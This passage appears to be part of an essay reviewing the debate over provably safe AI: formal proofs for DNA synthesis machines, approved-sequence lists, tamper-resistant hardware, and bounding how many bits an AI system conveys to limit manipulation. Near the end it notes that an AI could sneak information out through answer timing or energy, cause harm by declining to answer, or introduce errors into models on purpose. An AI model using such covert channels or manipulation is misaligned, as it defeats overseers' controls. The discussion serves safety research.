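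A measured error is less reliable when someone is looking for exceptions. A bit in a computer's memory nearly always keeps its value until a program changes it, and programmers assume that it will. But in an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Omohundro notes that attackers can use this to extract secret keys. A proof about the digital level would not reveal the problem, because the attack works through the electronics underneath.

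Omohundro proposes modeling the electronics as well, proving which access patterns cause errors, and rewriting programs to avoid them. This is plausible for a memory chip, because engineers designed it and know its layout. A living cell also has levels below the one a biologist models, but nobody designed them or has a complete plan of them. An AI system searching for a harmful sequence could find an exception to the model that had never appeared in ordinary experiments.

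### Ammann's reply to the critics

Ammann denies that her approach promises certainty. A proof can establish a limit on a risk, for example that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate approaches the correct limit as the computer runs longer.

Dickson anticipated this reply. He thinks a 1 per cent limit is of little interest for DNA synthesis, because a single failure could be a catastrophe. If a million orders each had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, we would expect 10,000 harmful orders. A much lower limit would help with ordinary customers, but if it were an average over many sequences, an attacker could order one of the dangerous ones. The limit would therefore have to hold for each sequence separately.

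Dickson also suspects that a proof with 50 per cent confidence would require almost as much biology as one with nearly 100 per cent. This seems right for unknown mechanisms, because we can't put a useful limit on a risk we don't understand. It is less convincing for failures we can count, such as valve failures.

Ammann's second reply is that the model only has to be a sound over-approximation. She adds that developers can limit how far ahead a proof has to extend. In one design, an advanced controller runs a system while a simpler backup stands by. The proof covers only the next couple of steps and shows that the backup could still return the system to safety. This keeps the accumulated error small, but it works only where recovery is possible, for example by shutting down a power station. It would not work for a virus that has begun to spread, because nobody can recall it.

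Third, Ammann recommends the approach only for areas with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

For DNA, Ammann proposes checking whether a virus can enter human cells at all, a narrower question than Dickson's, which requires predicting everything the virus would do in the body. A computer would compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and look for pairs that could let the virus in. If there are none, she argues, the virus cannot infect people. For a virus with 10 proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins, this would take 30,000 small calculations instead of a simulation of 36 trillion cells.

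The check would also reject some useful sequences, including certain gene therapies. Ammann therefore imagines a larger system in which laboratories prepare antibodies against proteins that fail the check. They would refuse to make any protein for which no antibody is possible, and would monitor the environment for signs of the others. She acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities.

This answers the argument about computing power well, because the narrower question avoids most of the simulation. But the proof would still need biological knowledge that is missing, namely a complete list of surface proteins and reliable limits on how each pair can interact. It would also cover only infections in people, not other harms such as damage to crops. Checking 30,000 pairs against a limit is simple mathematics, but nobody yet knows how to calculate limits that are both reliable and tight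 enough to be useful.

### A list of approved sequences

Omohundro thinks the critics misunderstood the proposal. In a reply to Hatfield-Dodds's talk, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark did not want a computer to work out which sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences. The proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list:

for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s is on the list

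The critics' reading was understandable, because the 2023 paper also claims that people can model physical and social systems precisely. The three versions of the proposal need very different kinds of knowledge:

| What the proof has to show | What people have to know |
|---|---|
| The sequence cannot harm anyone | How the human body reacts to any sequence |
| The virus cannot enter human cells | Every surface protein, and limits on how each interacts with viral proteins |
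| The machine makes only approved sequences | How the machine works |

Existing mathematics is probably sufficient for the approved list. The board could digitally sign each approved sequence, and the machine would check the signature before starting. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. Cryptography depends on unproved assumptions, for example that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers add these assumptions as axioms, so that everyone can see what the proof depends on.

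Dickson raises the practical objection that even if the proof is correct, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden way around the check. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular machine, together with hardware that resists tampering. Buyers would still have to trust the makers and inspectors of that hardware, but that is easier than taking every machine apart.

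The board has to make the biological decisions without a proof. If it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the theorem will still hold. The list also hinders research, because scientists often need sequences that nobody has made before, and each would need approval. In an online exchange, Hatfield-Dodds set the related exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate biosecurity research.

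### How much AI could help

Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but to help much less with modelling and specification. Proving software correct has become easier. In a more recent talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He also tested AI systems on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. They succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but in only 27 per cent in Lean. Progress like this could help to build a machine that keeps to an approved list.

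Ammann thinks AI can also help people write models. An assistant could suggest missing parts, search the scientific literature for hypotheses, and produce surprising examples that reveal a mistake in the specification. She wants people to be able to check the finished model, because an AI system that wrote it alone might introduce errors, by accident or on purpose.

Dickson doubts that human-level AI would be enough. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems, and he thinks human-level AI systems would just add more experts. He probably underestimates what a huge number of fast experts could do with existing data. His argument is more convincing where progress depends on experiments, because adding scientists doesn't make cells grow faster. An AI system could help choose better experiments, but someone would still have to carry them out.

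### Models of human psychology

Ammann's approach is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates contradict themselves by limiting the approach to well-understood areas when they discuss its feasibility but appealing to the dangers of powerful AI when they discuss its importance. He does not believe that anyone can produce over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful.

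He also thinks it would be pointless to monitor a system that really had a guarantee. That objection is weaker, because a monitor can detect that one of the proof's assumptions has failed, as with ACAS X.

Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allows any reaction to any message is sound, but a verifier using it would reject every AI system that communicates with people.

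A third commenter, Ammann, sketched a less extreme answer based on the amount of information that people receive. Like Dalrymple in his example of the mask, Ammann suggests requiring an AI system to prove that its solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit that the system chooses. If we assume that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits, people are safe from manipulation as long as they use the system fewer than N times.

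The only psychological fact in this model is the number N, and nobody knows its value. The commenter adds that N would depend on the period, since 1,000 bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year. The system might also send extra information through the time or energy it takes to answer. A count of bits limits how many different messages the system can send, but not the consequences of each one. If an operator asks whether an alarm is genuine, the system could cause an accident with a single bit by declining to answer.

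This restriction would also rule out most uses of AI. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain. Dalrymple's later guess of 5 to 12 per cent of GDP suggests that the share would be small.

Ammann thinks the approach can include human behaviour where the law of large numbers makes it predictable, though she does not claim to be able to model individuals. Suppose each of a million households has a 10 per cent chance of having its kettle on, independently of the others. Between 98,500 and 101,500 kettles will almost certainly be on, and a grid operator can use this range without knowing anything about any particular household.

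The calculation depends on households acting independently. If an AI system sends all of them the same persuasive message, they may all switch on their kettles at once. Unless someone knew how people respond to such messages, the model would have to allow for anything from zero to a million kettles. More expressive mathematics can represent this shared influence, but psychology is needed to set a limit on its strength.

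### A bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds has bet against a proof in a much easier case than DNA or human psychology. *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, proposes several projects for proving properties of physical systems, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that this project would fail, and Goldhaber, also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepted.

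Hatfield-Dodds wins unless, by the end of 2026, someone has produced a formally verified lock design that includes a proof against picking, and at least three consistent copies of the lock exist. The design must allow at least a thousand keys and be available in advance to any attacker. If such locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. Hatfield-Dodds stands to win $1,000 or lose $10,000, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks he is at least ten times as likely to win as to lose.

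A lock has few parts, engineers can choose its shape and materials, and the physics is well understood. These features also helped with ACAS X. But "picking" is harder to define than a near mid-air collision. One participant asked whether using a device that worked in a way no locksmith had thought of would count as picking. Another replied that any definition will have holes, and that finding a good definition is a large part of the problem. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds therefore agreed to let an arbiter settle disputes.
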